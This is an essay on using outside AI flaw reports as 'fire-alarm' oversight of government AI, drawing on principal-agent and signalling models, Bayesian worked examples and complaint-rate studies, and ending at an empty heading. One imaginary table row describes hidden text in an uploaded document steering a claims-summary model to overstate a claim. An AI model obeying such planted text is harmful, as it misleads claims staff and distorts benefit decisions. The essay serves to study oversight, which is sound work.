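# Outside reports of AI flaws as fire-alarm oversight of government AI

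## What are fire-alarm oversight and AI flaw reports?

In fire-alarm oversight, a legislature relies on outsiders, such as citizens, interest groups and journalists, to notice and report the failings of government agencies. Its counterpart is police-patrol oversight, in which the legislature, or a body working for it, inspects agencies on its own initiative. Both names come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which is about the US Congress, as is most later work.

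An AI flaw report is a structured account of a problem with an AI system, sent to someone who can act on it. Researchers and users already file these reports with AI developers, security coordination centres and public databases. Government agencies have adopted AI quickly, and legislators need a way to find out when it goes wrong. Flaw reports seem to be an existing source of such alarms, although nobody designed them for legislators.

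### Delegation and the knowledge gap

Legislatures need oversight because they delegate. For example, Congress passes a law on disability benefits and leaves an agency to decide the claims. In economic terms, Congress is the principal, the party that hands over a task, and the agency is the agent, the party that carries it out. Delegating saves legislators a lot of work, but the agency soon knows far more about that work than they do. Agency staff see the files, the error rates and the shortcuts, while members of Congress see only what reaches them. Oversight is the attempt to close this gap in knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2014) defines it broadly as the "review, monitoring, and supervision" of how policy is implemented.

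The sociologist Max Weber thought that officials guard their knowledge, and that an elected body that cannot see what they do has in effect given its power away. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) argues that the problem is narrower, because legislatures rarely surrender the power to overturn an agency's decisions or to punish it. They lose control only when they cannot tell which decisions deserve punishment. A legislator can find out in three ways, all of them flawed. She can look for herself, which takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating. She can ask the agency, which has the facts but may not want to share the embarrassing ones. Or she can listen to a knowledgeable third party, which saves her the work of looking, but that party may have its own interests. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) points out that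 the people who sound alarms are by definition affected by the agency's decisions, and that their reports are not necessarily credible. Later researchers have used signalling models to try to work out when a legislator should believe them anyway.

All three routes exist for government AI. Overseers can look for themselves through a direct audit, in which an official auditor with a right of access examines an agency's AI. In the United States, they can ask the agency by reading its AI use case inventory, the public list of AI uses that federal agencies must compile each year. They can listen to third parties by reading flaw reports, particularly those from outside reporters, who work for neither the system's developer nor the agency using it.

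Lupia and McCubbins worry about what the agency knows and the legislator does not, but with AI the agency may not know about a flaw either. An agency that buys a model is only its deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and a separate developer built it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, argue that neither developers nor deployers can find all the critical flaws in general-purpose AI by themselves, particularly when people use it in settings that nobody considered during development. An agency could therefore honestly report everything it knows about its AI and still leave out a flaw it has never seen. This is probably the best reason to involve outsiders, who may know about flaws that insiders have not found.

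### Why legislators might prefer alarms

Two cases from American military and veterans' care show the difference between patrol and fire-alarm oversight. In March 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the average time to complete a veteran's benefits claim had risen from 161 days in fiscal year 2009 to 260 days in fiscal year 2012. This was patrol oversight, and Kamarck, of the Brookings Institution, cited it in 2016 as typical of the management problems that GAO finds. In the case of the Walter Reed military hospital, reporters from *The Washington Post* raised the alarm. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, that neither the Pentagon nor the Department of Veterans Affairs had come forward about the trouble there.

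Three institutions carry out most official oversight. Committees are groups of legislators; each committee covers a subject, holds hearings and can demand documents and testimony. GAO, founded in 1921, is Congress's auditor. It examines federal programmes when members request it, when a statute requires it, or on its own initiative. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit and investigate, and report to both Congress and the agency's head.

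McCubbins and Schwartz argued in 1984 that what looked like Congress neglecting oversight was mostly a rational preference for fire alarms over patrols. Many earlier scholars had seen how little patrolling Congress did and concluded that it was neglecting its job. Some blamed the complexity of modern policy, which they thought left Congress unable to supervise the agencies it had empowered. Others thought that members wanted to keep the bureaucracy out of politics, or that Congress was too decentralised to build strong oversight bodies.

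Their argument assumes that members of Congress want credit from potential supporters. A member who patrols spends hours on agency decisions that turn out to be fine, and any violation she finds may have hurt nobody she represents. When she responds to an alarm, somebody has already complained and can thank her for stepping in. Kamarck adds that alarms today make headlines, unlike routine monitoring.

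Alarms also require little time and money from Congress, because citizens, interest groups, courts and the agencies themselves supply most of both. McCubbins and Schwartz did not claim that alarms use fewer of society's resources than patrols.

Because a patrol can only sample, it will also miss violations, including some that matter a great deal to the people they hurt. Legislators often make this worse by writing vague goals into statutes. An inspector may be unable to say whether an agency has broken a law that requires it to act "reasonably". A complaint gives Congress an injured party and a concrete case, which it can use to decide what it meant. Similarly, a law might require accurate benefit decisions without saying how many wrong ones an AI model may make, and the first serious complaint would force legislators to decide.

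Congress still has to set up fire-alarm oversight by passing rules that let outsiders see what agencies are doing, object and sue. Lupia and McCubbins give the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 as an example. It requires an agency that wants to make a rule to announce its plan, take comments and expose its draft to criticism. Environmental statutes went further and let more kinds of people challenge an agency in court. Bawn notes that when Congress makes it easier for particular groups to complain, it also chooses whose interests it will hear about.

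The difficulty with the 1984 argument is that a Congress with effective alarms looks much the same from outside as one that neglects oversight, since both carry out few inspections. A lack of complaints is good news only if real failings reliably produce complaints, and in some fields they plainly do not. Grossman and Simon describe intelligence agencies as such a field, since classification leaves Congress with very few outsiders who could raise an alarm. Government AI is mostly not secret in that sense, but a person whose claim an agency rejects may not know that a model was involved.

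Sean Gailmard raised a different objection. When several overseers share an interest in watching the same agency and can learn from each other's findings, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Oversight can then fall short of what they would jointly want, even though they agree about what the agency should do and each behaves rationally. The 1984 argument therefore explains why individual members would favour alarms, but it does not show that the public gets enough oversight. However, Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, used new data to suggest that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed. Part of the neglect that McCubbins and Schwartz set out to explain may have been oversight that scholars had not counted.

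### What counts as a flaw

Longpre and colleagues define a few terms for things that go wrong with AI. The table gives their definitions, slightly shortened, with examples from an imaginary model that summarises medical files for staff who decide disability claims.

| Term | Definition | Imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The model leaves handwritten doctors' notes out of its summaries, although agency policy tells staff to weigh all the evidence |
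| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A claims officer trusts such a summary and rejects a valid claim |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (the safety engineer's word) | Staff have so little time per claim that they rarely open the original file |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (the security specialist's word) | Hidden text in an uploaded document can steer the model into describing a claim as stronger than it is |

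Hazard and vulnerability have the same definition but come from different professions, and security people tend to have an attacker in mind. Flaw is the broadest of the four terms because it covers problems whether or not they involve malice or have caused harm yet. This breadth matters for oversight. In McCubbins and Schwartz's 1984 account, complaints come from people whom an agency has already hurt, whereas a researcher can report the missing doctors' notes before anyone loses a benefit. Such an early alarm is worth more because there is still time to prevent the damage. But it involves no injured constituent, so by their reasoning a legislator has less to gain from answering it.

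Flaw reports also go to recipients other than Congress. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems, run by AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, security bodies such as the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, and incident databases. None of the 12 belongs to a legislature, so a report can reach its intended recipient without Congress learning of it.

### Too many systems to inspect

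Inspecting everything would avoid these problems, and the inventory gives some idea of how much there is to inspect. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) counts 710 entries in the 2023 release, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, a fivefold rise in two years. In each entry, an agency answers questions about one use of AI: its purpose, its outputs, whether it is in operation yet, how the agency classifies its impact and what the agency does about the risks. Some of the growth may reflect fuller reporting rather than new AI, and the inventory has defects that matter for matching models to agencies. Even so, the list is plainly too long for legislators to read closely, let alone check.

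The House of Representatives held 405 hearings unconnected to a specific bill in 2019 and 2020, on all subjects, according to The Conversation's *Jan 6 hearings are only the tip of the iceberg*. At that rate, the House would need nearly 18 years to get through the 2025 list, even if it devoted every hearing to a single AI use. Staff is also limited. Kamarck counted 7,203 people working in members' offices in 2016, against roughly 2.7 million civilian federal employees and nearly 1.5 million military personnel.

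Many entries probably need no attention, so a sensible patrol would check a sample, starting with high-impact AI, the federal category for uses with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies have extra duties for these uses, such as impact assessments, monitoring and providing a way to appeal. But agencies assign the label themselves, so a patrol that follows the labels still depends on agencies' own reports, whereas fire alarms don't.

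### Five steps from fault to remedy

For a flaw report to work as oversight, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone notices a fault.
2. That person reports it. When nobody does, the result is a missed fault: a real failing that no report describes.
3. Someone ties the report to an agency. A report about a commercial model may name the model and its developer, and say nothing about which agencies use it.
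4. A legislator believes the report and acts on it. This requires triage, the sorting of incoming reports by validity and urgency, because some will be false alarms that point to a failing where there is none.
5. The agency changes what it does, by repairing the system, say, or by withdrawing it.

This route remedies a fault only if all five steps succeed. If p₁ is the chance that someone notices the fault, p₂ the chance that a noticed fault leads to a report, and so on, then the chance of a remedy is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If, for illustration, each step succeeds 80% of the time, only about a third of faults are remedied. If each succeeds half the time, about 3% are. Improving a single step may therefore do little, as when a perfect reporting form raises p₂ to 1 but nobody can work out which agency has the problem.

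No published study appears to follow a set of faults through all five steps, for AI or for anything else that agencies do. Studies have instead examined individual steps. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists had learned a good deal about the institutional devices that control agencies, but far less about when individual legislators decide to intervene, which is the fourth step. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, addresses the fifth step and concludes that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. That is encouraging about the fifth step, but it doesn't show how many faults never reach a legislator.

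The five steps could also make alarms look weaker than they are, because an agency that expects complaints may behave better before anyone complains. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) traces this effect back to the 1984 argument. If an agency tests a model more carefully because it fears a report from an outside researcher, the alarm has worked, but there is no report to count.

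## When should a legislator believe an alarm?

Fear of complaints can improve an agency's behaviour only if legislators sometimes believe the complaints. A legislator who hears that a benefits agency's AI rejects valid claims usually can't tell whether this is true. The person who told her may know, but he may also have a reason to mislead her, for instance if he works for a rival supplier or opposes any use of AI in government.

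A legislator deciding whether to believe an alarm faces what economists call a signalling problem, because she has to infer the truth from what a better informed party says or does. Lupia and McCubbins point out that a liar needs both an opportunity and a motive. Everyone who reports to a legislator has the opportunity, so she has to think about motives. They also distinguish learning from knowledge. She learns whenever a message gives her good reason to revise her estimate of what is likely, even if she remains far from certain, so in some circumstances she can learn even from a liar.

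### A game between a legislator and a reporter

Lupia and McCubbins (1994) used models in *Learning from Oversight* to derive the conditions under which legislators can cope with officials who know more than they do. Their companion article from the same year, *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, works through a numerical example. The example below puts their numbers in an invented AI setting to make them easier to follow.

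Suppose an agency decides claims with AI, and its staff check 20% of the decisions by hand. The agency proposes a new system. The legislator can approve it or keep the old one, but she doesn't know what share of decisions staff would check under the new system. She wants them to check 50%, while the agency wants 10%. Each prefers the system that comes closer to the share they want.

The game begins when a reporter who knows how the new system would work tells the legislator that it would be better or worse for her than the old one. He may lie. A third party called the verifier then reveals the truth with probability v, and otherwise stays silent. The legislator can then pay to investigate for herself before she approves or rejects the proposal. If the verifier catches the reporter lying, he faces a penalty t, so the expected penalty for lying is t × v.

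Without a reporter, a legislator who thinks every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely will expect the new system to be 25 points away from her favourite on average. The old one is 30 points away, so she approves the new one. But the agency knew that she couldn't tell the difference and proposed its own favourite, 10%, which is 40 points away from hers. Her bet was sensible, but refusing would have left her 10 points closer to her favourite.

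Suppose there is also a reporter who secretly agrees with the agency. The legislator thinks there is an 80% chance that he wants what she wants, and he faces no penalty for lying. He tells her that the new system is better, and she approves it. Her trust in him was reasonable, but it didn't help her, because she again ends up with 10%.

In the last version, the reporter's expected penalty for lying equals 10 points. Lying would move the outcome from 20% to 10%, a gain of 10 points, which the penalty cancels. He therefore truthfully reports that the new system is worse, and the legislator keeps the old one. The result is still 30 points from what she wants, but it is the better of her two options.

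### Four grounds for belief

In the model, four conditions help the legislator learn: shared interests, costly action, penalties for lying and a chance of verification. Except in a few extreme cases, none of them is necessary or sufficient on its own. If all four are missing, she learns nothing from reporters. An AI flaw report that is anonymous, free to file and reproducible is very weak on some conditions, such as costly action and penalties for lying, but very strong on verification.

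If the legislator is certain that the reporter wants the same outcome as she does, she can treat his message as true. If she is certain that he wants the opposite, and nothing else keeps him honest, she should disregard it, even though it may be true. Bawn doubts that the first case is common. Legislators answer to varied constituents and have to compromise with each other, so their preferences usually lie between those of the interest groups on either side. But they tend to know what the groups want. Congress is more likely to be sure of the Sierra Club's or the National Coal Association's views on air quality than of what current policy achieves. A legislator can allow for a bias she knows about. She can't do this with an anonymous flaw report, because she can't tell whether it came from a rejected claimant or a rival supplier.

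People rarely spend money or effort on something that brings them no benefit, so a legislator can learn from a costly action. Lupia and McCubbins apply this to the agency rather than the reporter. If proposing a new system costs the agency the equivalent of 5 points, the legislator can infer that the new share of checks won't be between 15% and 25%, because so small a change wouldn't be worth the cost. In their example, the new share's expected distance from her favourite falls only from 25 points to about 24, and she still approves the proposal. At a cost of 10 points or more, the agency would gain nothing by proposing its favourite and would keep the old system.

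The same logic applies to reporters, and Bawn lists costly action among the reasons for believing a source. A free report proves very little about the person who files it. The work behind it may prove more, since someone who documents 500 trials presumably cares about the result, although AI tools make the testing and writing easier. A filing fee would restore some of the signal, but I doubt many legislators would want one, because it would also deter the claimant who has just lost her benefits.

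Penalties for lying work if the chance of being caught, the chance of then being punished, and the size of the punishment are all above zero. None of them has to be large. Lobbyists, for example, compete for a few minutes of a member's time and may lose their access if they mislead her. A modest penalty mainly deters lies with little at stake, because a reporter with a lot at stake may still risk it. Someone who reports a flaw anonymously has no access or reputation to lose, so his expected penalty is roughly zero. Someone who reports under a pseudonym with a record of accurate reports would face some penalty, because he could lose the reputation attached to that name.

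A legislator who has a report checked may learn the truth directly, and a reporter who expects a check has less to gain from lying. Lupia and McCubbins suggest that legislators can create verifiers by encouraging competition between groups with opposing interests that would enjoy exposing each other. This works best on issues that matter to many informed groups. Legislators can also ask an official body such as GAO to check reports.

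A reproducible flaw report is strong on this last ground because anyone with access to the same system can repeat the test, regardless of who wrote the report or why. In the model, a legislator with a reliable verifier can learn from a reporter even if the reporter has different interests, gives up nothing to report and faces no penalty. Anonymity therefore matters much less when somebody runs the test. If nobody does, the legislator has little more reason to believe the report than to believe a rumour.

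### When groups and agencies plan ahead

Lupia and McCubbins take the agency's proposal and the available reporters largely as given. Banks and Weingast (1992), in *The Political Control of Bureaucracies under Asymmetric Information*, start earlier, when politicians design the agency. In their model, interest groups gain influence because they can tell politicians how well an agency is performing. Politicians foresee that the agency will exploit what it knows, so they design it with that in mind. A major consequence is that agencies serve organised groups. For AI, this suggests that an agency whose clients can afford to test its models may get more useful scrutiny, but may also be more responsive to those clients than to anyone else.

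Epstein and O'Halloran (1995), in *A Theory of Strategic Oversight*, are more optimistic about reports from groups with a stake in the outcome. In their model, groups act strategically but still endorse proposals truthfully, even without an explicit penalty for lying. Agencies often moderate their proposals to win a group's support, so the threat of an alarm can be enough to bring concessions. When several groups lobby, legislators can learn from which groups support a proposal and which oppose it.

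If a suppliers' association supports every government AI project and a campaign group opposes every one, a legislator learns little about a particular project from either position. She learns more if a disability charity that backed several earlier projects opposes this one. She can make this comparison only if she knows who is speaking, so anonymity has a real drawback even when a report includes a reproducible test.

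Even truthful alarms can mislead when they all come from one side. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, show how lopsided outside information leads to lopsided rules of political control, which make regulation biased and inconsistent. Drug approval may be an example. A Cato Institute article on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports the complaint that the agency is too cautious because it expects public condemnation when it approves a drug it shouldn't have. The article also quotes Margaret Hamburg, a former FDA commissioner, who joked that people see the agency as having only two speeds, too fast and too slow. So the FDA evidently hears complaints from both sides, though they may not be equally forceful.

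Complaints about benefit decisions look more one-sided. Cameron and Gordon describe a model by Prendergast in which clients complain when an agency refuses them a benefit, but not when it grants one by mistake. An AI system that screens claims for fraud would have the same problem, because people it wrongly accuses will complain and fraudsters it misses will not. Even if every complaint were accurate, a legislator who responded only to complaints would push the agency towards approving too many claims.

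Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, add that bias arises when the information is crude compared with the problem an agency has to solve. A report that a model makes mistakes is crude in this sense, because the legislator would also need to know how often it makes them and whether the caseworkers it replaced made more.

### How much should an alarm change her mind?

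Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of a fault after an alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm when the system is faulty, divided by the chance of an alarm when it is sound. If a campaigner denounces every system, his alarms have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should not change a legislator's belief about whether a system is faulty.

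Suppose that 2% of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory are seriously faulty, and that outsiders raise alarms about 30% of the faulty uses and 3% of the sound ones. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. They give the following numbers, rounded so that the totals add up.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously faulty | 22 | 50 | 72 |
| Sound | 106 | 3,433 | 3,539 |
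| Total | 128 | 3,483 | 3,611 |

The odds of a fault before any alarm are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Outsiders have a 30% chance of complaining about a faulty system and a 3% chance of complaining about a sound one, so the likelihood ratio is 10. An alarm therefore raises the odds to about 0.2, which is a probability of about 17%. Roughly five out of six alarms are false because systems without faults are so much more common.

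A lack of complaints only slightly lowers the chance that a system is faulty, from 2% to just under 1.5%. Nobody complained about 70% of the faulty systems.

Making alarms more believable wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of missed faults. If penalties or checks halved the false alarm rate from 3% to 1.5%, an alarm would imply a 29% chance of a fault, but outsiders would still miss 70% of faults. If outsiders instead reported 60% of faults and the false alarm rate stayed at 3%, an alarm would imply the same 29% chance, and they would miss only 40%. The four grounds for belief mostly concern the honesty of people who report, so they do little about faults that nobody notices.

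### When is it worth looking?

A 17% chance of a fault may sound too low to bother with, but a legislator doesn't need to believe an alarm in order to act on it. She should investigate when

probability of a fault × benefit of fixing it > cost of looking

Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and always finds any serious fault, and fixing that fault is worth $1 million. A legislator should then investigate whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 5%. An alarm raises the estimated chance from below this threshold to above it.

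Under these assumptions, investigating all 128 alarms costs about $6.4 million and yields about $22 million in benefits. Investigating the whole inventory would cost about $181 million and yield only $72 million. This comparison illustrates the case for fire alarms, although relying on them leaves 50 serious faults in place.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much fixing a fault is worth. If it were worth $10 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and she should inspect every system even without a complaint. If it were worth $200,000, the threshold would rise to 25%, and she should ignore a single alarm. An alarm affects her decision only when the threshold is between roughly 1.5% and 17%. For AI uses that could do very serious harm, waiting for an alarm is therefore probably a mistake, even if alarms are fairly reliable.

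### A hundred reports of one flaw

Several independent alarms about the same system can be much stronger evidence than one. In the example, a second independent alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 10 again, which raises the chance to 67%. A third raises it to 95%.

Reports about AI will often not be independent. Suppose one person posts a claim about a benefits model online, and 99 others read it and file reports without checking anything. Once the first claim exists, the other reports are as likely to arrive if the claim is false as if it is true. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance of a fault stays at 17%.

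If all 99 people instead repeat the original test and get the same result, the legislator can be confident that the model gives that answer. But if the test was flawed, say because its author misread the benefit rules, all hundred reports share the mistake. They also still describe only one flaw, and a widely used system will attract more reports than an obscure one with the same flaw. A test by someone using different methods, or an admission from the developer, would be better evidence than another hundred repetitions.

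The calculation above treats each of the 3,611 uses separately, but different agencies can rely on the same model. If 200 of the uses relied on one commercial model, a single report about it could set off 200 false alarms if it was mistaken, or reveal 200 faults if it was correct. Legislators should therefore group reports by their underlying evidence before counting them.

### Testing instead of trusting

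Cameron and Gordon's model concerns voters who judge an elected official, but it shows why checkable evidence matters. They compare cheap talk, which voters can't check, with hard evidence, which voters can accept as fact. If the official's election opponent can offer only cheap talk, he will allege failure whatever happened, so voters learn nothing from him. With hard evidence, his bias matters much less. He will still hide good news, but the bad news he produces is real. If the official can also publish hard evidence of her successes, the two will together reveal everything that either knows, much as opposing lawyers do in an ideal trial.

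A reproducible test can turn a flaw report from an unverified claim into something close to hard evidence. In the invented example, suppose a repeat test succeeds for 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. A successful repeat multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the chance of a fault from 17% to about 95%. A failed one lowers it to about 2%, where it was before the report. The test may also be cheap. If it costs $500 and fixing a fault is still worth $1 million, even a report with a 0.1% chance of being right is worth testing, provided the test is nearly as good as a full investigation.

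However, the test may prove less than the reporter claims. A reporter could try 10,000 questions and submit the one that produced a terrible answer. Anyone could reproduce that answer, but it would show only that the failure is possible, not that it is common. The legislator's staff should ask how many attempts the reporter made and, ideally, have someone else test a fresh sample of questions. They also need to know whether the agency's own version of the system behaves the same way.

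Hard evidence has a less obvious drawback, which is that it can make officials too cautious. In Cameron and Gordon's model, an official of limited ability chooses between a new policy and the status quo, and her own information about which is better is right with probability q. Suppose that evidence of a failure is more likely to surface under the new policy, with probability π₁, than under the status quo, with probability π₀. When her information favours the new policy, she will nevertheless reject it if

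π₁ / π₀ > q / (1 − q)

An official could easily keep a team of caseworkers even when he thinks a new AI system would be better, because outsiders can rerun a model but can't rerun a caseworker's decision. An official who is right 60% of the time would avoid the AI once its failures were more than 1.5 times as likely to be exposed as the caseworkers' failures. For an official who is right 80% of the time, the threshold is four times. Letting officials publish evidence of success removes this distortion when the reporter is an election opponent, who will attack any mistake. It doesn't always remove it when the reporter simply dislikes the policy, because an official can then avoid bad publicity by giving the reporter what he wants.

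## Who raises alarms and who stays silent?

A legislator can judge only the alarms that reach her. The worked example above assumed that outsiders report 30% of serious faults, but nobody has measured the real figure for government AI. That figure depends on who can see a fault and what they stand to gain or lose by reporting it.

| Possible reporter | What they can see | What they may gain | What they risk |
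|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Their own case, and sometimes the agency's reasons | A corrected decision | Time, privacy and trouble with an agency they depend on |
| Agency staff | Case files, internal instructions and how colleagues use the tool | Relief from a bad tool | Demotion or dismissal |
| Contractors' staff | The system's design, test results and known defects | Protection from later blame | Their job, and their employer's contract |
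| Academic researchers | Public models and published data | Publications and reputation | Loss of access to the model, or legal threats |
| Journalists | Leaked documents, interviews and public records | Readers and prestige | Lawsuits, and harm to their sources |
| Advocacy groups | Many people's cases side by side | Publicity, donations and policy changes | Their credibility, and access to officials |
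| Rival vendors | Weaknesses common to this kind of product | The contract | Annoying a possible customer |

Staff at agencies and their contractors can also alert legislators, although they are not strictly outside reporters. They generally see the most, but they also risk the most by speaking up. An affected person knows her own circumstances better than the agency does, so she can often tell that a decision is wrong, but she usually can't tell whether the model made the same mistake with thousands of other people. An advocacy group that handles fifty similar cases is much more likely to spot the pattern, although it will tend to look for patterns that suit its cause. Researchers can measure how often a public model fails, but they seldom get to test the version that an agency uses.

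Journalists can talk to both claimants and insiders, but they need a story. They would cover a model that denies a dying man his pension, but probably not one that underpays 100,000 people by $3 a month, even though the losses total $3.6 million a year. Rival vendors understand the technology and are happy to criticise a competitor, unless their own product has the same flaw.

Speaking up is sometimes a serious risk for ordinary people. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email*, describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents went to David Streever's home over a harsh email he had sent five months earlier to Todd Lyons, an ICE official. A court order now bars the federal government from making further threats against him. Streever was not reporting a fault, but someone whose immigration case depends on the same department might well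 stay silent about one.

### Complaints reveal one kind of error

Affected people are probably the largest of these groups, but they rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models how this silence affects the officials who make the decisions.

In the model, an official decides whether a client should get a benefit. Her information is right with probability q, and the client knows the truth. The client can then complain, and the official's superior can investigate. If an investigation shows she was wrong, the superior corrects the decision and the official is penalized.

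Suppose her information suggests that she should refuse. If she refuses, there is a 1 − q chance that she is wrong. The client will then complain, and her superior will investigate with probability c. If she approves the claim against her own judgement, there is a q chance that she is wrong, but the client has no reason to complain. Her superior will find the mistake only if he happens to check an approval that nobody has questioned, which he does with probability a. In simplified form, she will therefore refuse only if

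(1 − q) × c ≤ q × a

If an official is right 80% of the time and her agency investigates half of all complaints, her superior has to check at least one in eight of the approvals that nobody complains about. Otherwise, she is safer approving claims that she thinks are bad. Agencies in the model deal with this by ignoring some justified complaints and checking more cases that nobody has complained about. Both practices keep officials honest, though they look like bad management. The agencies also take longer over decisions, since an official who is more certain has less to fear from an investigation.

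With a fraud-scoring system, whoever chooses the score at which the agency blocks a claim faces the same pressure. The table compares two such scores for an imaginary system, assuming that a quarter of wrongly blocked claimants complain.

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims that the agency blocks | 900 | 300 |
| Fraudulent claims that the agency pays | 500 | 1,200 |
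| Total errors | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Complaints | 225 | 75 |

Moving to the lenient setting cuts complaints by two thirds but increases the number of errors. It may still be the right choice, because blocking an honest family's income for three months could do much more harm than paying a fraudulent claim. But a legislator who sees only the complaints can't make that comparison, because she doesn't know how many fraudulent claims the agency pays. To find out, someone has to examine a random sample of approved claims.

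The bias is weaker when one person's gain is visibly another's loss. For example, companies that lose a government contract have good reason to complain about the winner. Most benefits, however, cause no visible loss to anyone else.

A companion paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast 2002), goes further, arguing that when clients and the public want different things, complaints can leave everyone worse off overall, so it may be efficient to restrict them. I would be wary of applying this to AI. The 2003 model assumes that complaining takes almost no effort, so that people with a real grievance speak up, but in practice most of them don't.

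### How many people complain?

Some of the best evidence comes from American workplaces. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) reports a survey of shop and food service workers about labour standards violations and how they responded. Out of every 1,000 workers, about 380 had experienced a violation. Roughly 100 of those complained, mostly to management, and only about five reported it to a state or federal agency. Fear of retaliation was the main reason for the gap. Unionised workers complained to the government at about eight times the rate of others. Unions may not have caused all of this difference, but it suggests that a legal aid clinic or a claimants' group could greatly increase the number of AI complaints that reach officials.

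A legislator probably can't estimate the number of victims by scaling up the number of complaints, because the share of victims who complain seems to vary. An earlier study, *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, compared complaints with actual compliance under two federal laws, one on wages and hours and the other on workplace safety. Complaint rates varied a lot between industries, but compliance explained only a relatively small part of the variation. An agency that sends its inspectors wherever complaints are most common may therefore miss some of the worst workplaces.

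These figures apply only roughly to AI. Unlike a worker, a rejected claimant has no boss to fear, and she has a strong reason to appeal. But she may not know that a model was involved, whereas a worker can often see that her pay is short. The split between management and government probably carries over, because a claimant who wins an appeal to the agency has solved her problem, and the legislature may never hear about it.

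Low complaint rates matter less when a fault harms many people, because a single complaint can be enough to reveal it. If each of n victims independently has a 1.4% chance of telling the government, as in the workplace survey, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.986ⁿ

The chance that at least one victim complains is 13% for 10 victims, 51% for 50 and 94% for 200, so faults that harm only a few people are the most likely to stay hidden. But the calculation overstates the chance of catching large faults, because the victims may all stay silent for the same reason, for instance if none of their rejection letters mentioned AI. And a legislator who receives one complaint about a fault with 200 victims may take it for an isolated mistake.

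### Whose complaints arrive?

Some groups of people also report problems less readily than others, but this is hard to measure because a neighbourhood with few complaints may have few problems. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) solves this with duplicate reports. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, and the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people in that area report problems.

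In its basic form, the method divides the number of further reports by the total time during which people could have made them. If people make 20 further reports about the trees in one area over 40 days of observation, the reporting rate is one every two days, so a new fault there will go unreported for about two days on average.

Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020. They accounted for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the risk it posed. For a typical hazardous tree, the estimated delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. In a comparison of smaller areas, people in downtown Manhattan reported problems at three times the rate of people in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population.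 The number of problems that residents reported per tree did not show which areas reported faster, and was even slightly lower in those areas.

Chicago also had large gaps between neighbourhoods, but some demographic patterns differed. A legislator therefore shouldn't assume the same groups stay silent everywhere.

The method works best for public problems that strangers come across independently. It might suit a faulty chatbot on an agency's website, if people don't copy each other's reports. A wrongful benefit decision is more like bed bugs in a flat, a private problem that Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't easily handle.

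*Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New Yorkers' complaints about heat and hot water, which are fairly private problems, with the physical condition of their buildings. In about 19% of buildings, residents complained more or less than the building's condition would predict. Socioeconomic status, household characteristics and language proficiency all affected how likely people were to complain. The same factors probably affect who reports AI flaws, particularly when the form asks for technical details in English.

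The design of the complaint system also affects who complains. In November 2018 the US Postal Service moved its discrimination complaints from phone and mail to a mainly online system. According to *The limits of using grievance procedures to combat workplace discrimination*, complaints alleging sex discrimination rose by about 40%, mostly in counties with better broadband. This does not show that discrimination itself rose by 40%, or that it was worse where the internet was faster.

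### Faults that outsiders can't see

Some problems are hard to notice, even for people willing to report them. In the New York data, the estimated delay for damage involving roots, sewers or pavements was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens, about 50 times as long as for a hazardous tree. City inspectors pointed out that much of this damage is underground.

Some AI faults are hidden from the people they harm. Suppose a model ranks unemployed people for a training programme and the agency invites those at the top. A woman wrongly ranked near the bottom receives no letter, so she has no decision to appeal against and no reason to think anything went wrong. Even people who do receive a decision can't tell from their own case that a model has a statistical fault, such as wrongly rejecting 6% of rural claimants and 3% of urban ones.

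When an agency doesn't announce that it uses AI, people may still complain about the effects without mentioning AI. If a model puts a claimant's file at the back of the queue, she will complain that the agency is slow. Her complaint is accurate, but a search for reports about AI won't find it.

Classified military systems are the extreme case. Outsiders may learn that a strike hit the wrong building, but they can't tell whether a model picked the target or a person misread a map. Only insiders could report that the model was at fault, and some of them have the weakest legal protection.

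### Do staff notice errors?

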